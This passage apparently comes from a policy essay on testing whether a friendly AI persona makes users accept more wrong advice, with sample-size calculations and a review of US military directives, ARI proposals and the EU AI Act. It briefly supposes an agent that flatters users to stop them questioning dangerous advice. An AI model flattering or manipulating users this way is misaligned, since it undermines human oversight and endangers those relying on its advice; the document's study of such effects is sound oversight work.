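4. Record how often users accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.
5. Reject the friendly version unless the results rule out a rise in acceptance of wrong advice larger than a margin fixed beforehand.

The last step puts the burden of proof on the developer. A small test fails because it leaves too much uncertainty to rule out a rise. If the buyer rejected a manner only when a test found a statistically significant rise, a developer could pass by testing very few people.

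The table assumes a margin of five percentage points and independent decisions. It shows how much wrong advice users of each version must see for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size at the 5% significance level. The two blocks are the same length, so a quarter of all the advice is wrong.

| Wrong advice accepted: neutral, friendly | Wrong advice needed per version | Total decisions per version |
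|---|---|---|
| 10%, 15% | 680 | 2,700 |
| 20%, 25% | 1,090 | 4,400 |
| 35%, 40% | 1,470 | 5,900 |
| 50%, 55% | 1,560 | 6,200 |

If users accept 20% of wrong advice from both versions, a test needs about 1,000 pieces of wrong advice per version to have an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval will exclude a five-percentage-point rise in that rate.

Decisions by the same person are not independent, which increases the required sample size further. Suppose each user makes 80 decisions, 20 of them with wrong advice. If those 20 responses were independent, collecting 1,090 responses to wrong advice would take about 55 users per version. If they have a correlation of 0.1, the test needs 2.9 times as much data, or about 160 users per version. That is feasible for quick judgements in a simulator, such as identifying aircraft, but probably not for planning exercises that last hours.

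These figures also show that the existing experiments could detect only large effects. The 199 people in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues saw about 300 wrong answers in each tone, roughly a fifth of the number the table requires at their starting rate of about 35%. The experiment could detect a rise of 18 points but would probably have missed a rise of five points.

A five-point margin may be too wide for lethal decisions. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time, and accepting wrong advice does 20 times as much harm as accepting right advice does good. A manner that raises acceptance of right advice by five points then does net harm if it raises acceptance of wrong advice by more than 2.25 points. Detecting a 2.25-point rise from a 20% acceptance rate would take about 5,200 pieces of wrong advice per version. A buyer who can't afford such a test could reasonably default to the neutral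 version.

Comparing the two levels of reliability would also show whether a friendly manner makes users less sensitive to an agent's quality, but detecting that effect takes about four times as many decisions as detecting an overall shift of the same size. The test uses fixed advice, so it can't show whether the friendly persona makes the model less accurate. The developer would have to test that separately, as Rule 6 requires.

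### What military policy and law require

Gulati and Oliver (2026) point out in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that users' trust often comes from how designers shape the interaction, while policies tend to treat trust as something a system should deserve. The main military and legal instruments mostly treat it that way too.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. These interfaces must show the system's status and make clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the system. The requirements support Rule 3, but they don't address how friendly an interface is, so a system that flattered its operator could satisfy all of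 them.

The directive partly supports Rule 6. An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change enough to fall outside the original approval. Retraining a model to be warmer might count as a change of algorithm, but adding a few lines to its instructions probably would not. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover a tool that only recommends courses of action.

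This policy may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to warn against a revision that shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised directive appears to be public as of December 2026. Congress was also considering rules on autonomous weapons in its annual defence bill. The Senate's draft was more specific than the House's, which left more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

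The Pentagon created the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023 to research ways of measuring whether people's trust in an AI system matches how trustworthy the system is. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the Army's part of this work, which collected data from 114 soldiers at six kinds of event, from tabletop war games to live firing. In one event, 18 soldiers used three armed drones that succeeded at different rates, which is the kind of variation a calibration test needs, but the event ended when all three drones broke.

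The Army team also wrote a new trust questionnaire for soldiers, which included comparisons between the AI and a "battle buddy". Its items did not group together as a measure of trust should, and the team planned to revise it. None of the events varied how friendly a system was.

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require AI systems to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the military could buy them. Each system would come with a model card, a standard document listing its training data, known failures, and suitable and unsuitable uses. This would put much of Rule 3 into law, but the proposal does not mention an agent's manner.

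ARI also wants people to have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. It bases this partly on a study of drivers and partly on the shootdown of the Tornado. ARI says the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide, but the British inquiry put it at about a minute. If a minute was not enough for a crew with no independent way to check the target, a five-second minimum would not have saved the aircraft. The rule might not have covered Patriot anyway, because the proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems. ARI acknowledges that time is not enough without training and a good interface.

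The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes closest to regulating an agent's manner. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An agent that flattered users to stop them questioning dangerous advice might qualify, but ordinary warmth almost certainly would not. Article 14 requires designers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, including by helping overseers stay aware of automation bias, but does not mention that a friendly manner could contribute to that bias.

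The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It could therefore cover a diagnostic assistant in a civilian hospital, but not a targeting assistant built only for an army.

None of these instruments sets a standard for an agent's social manner or requires anyone to test its effect on reliance. An easy first step would be to add this information to ARI's model card. The card could list the persona the developer tested, how much wrong advice users accepted from that persona and from a neutral version, and which changes would make those results out of date.
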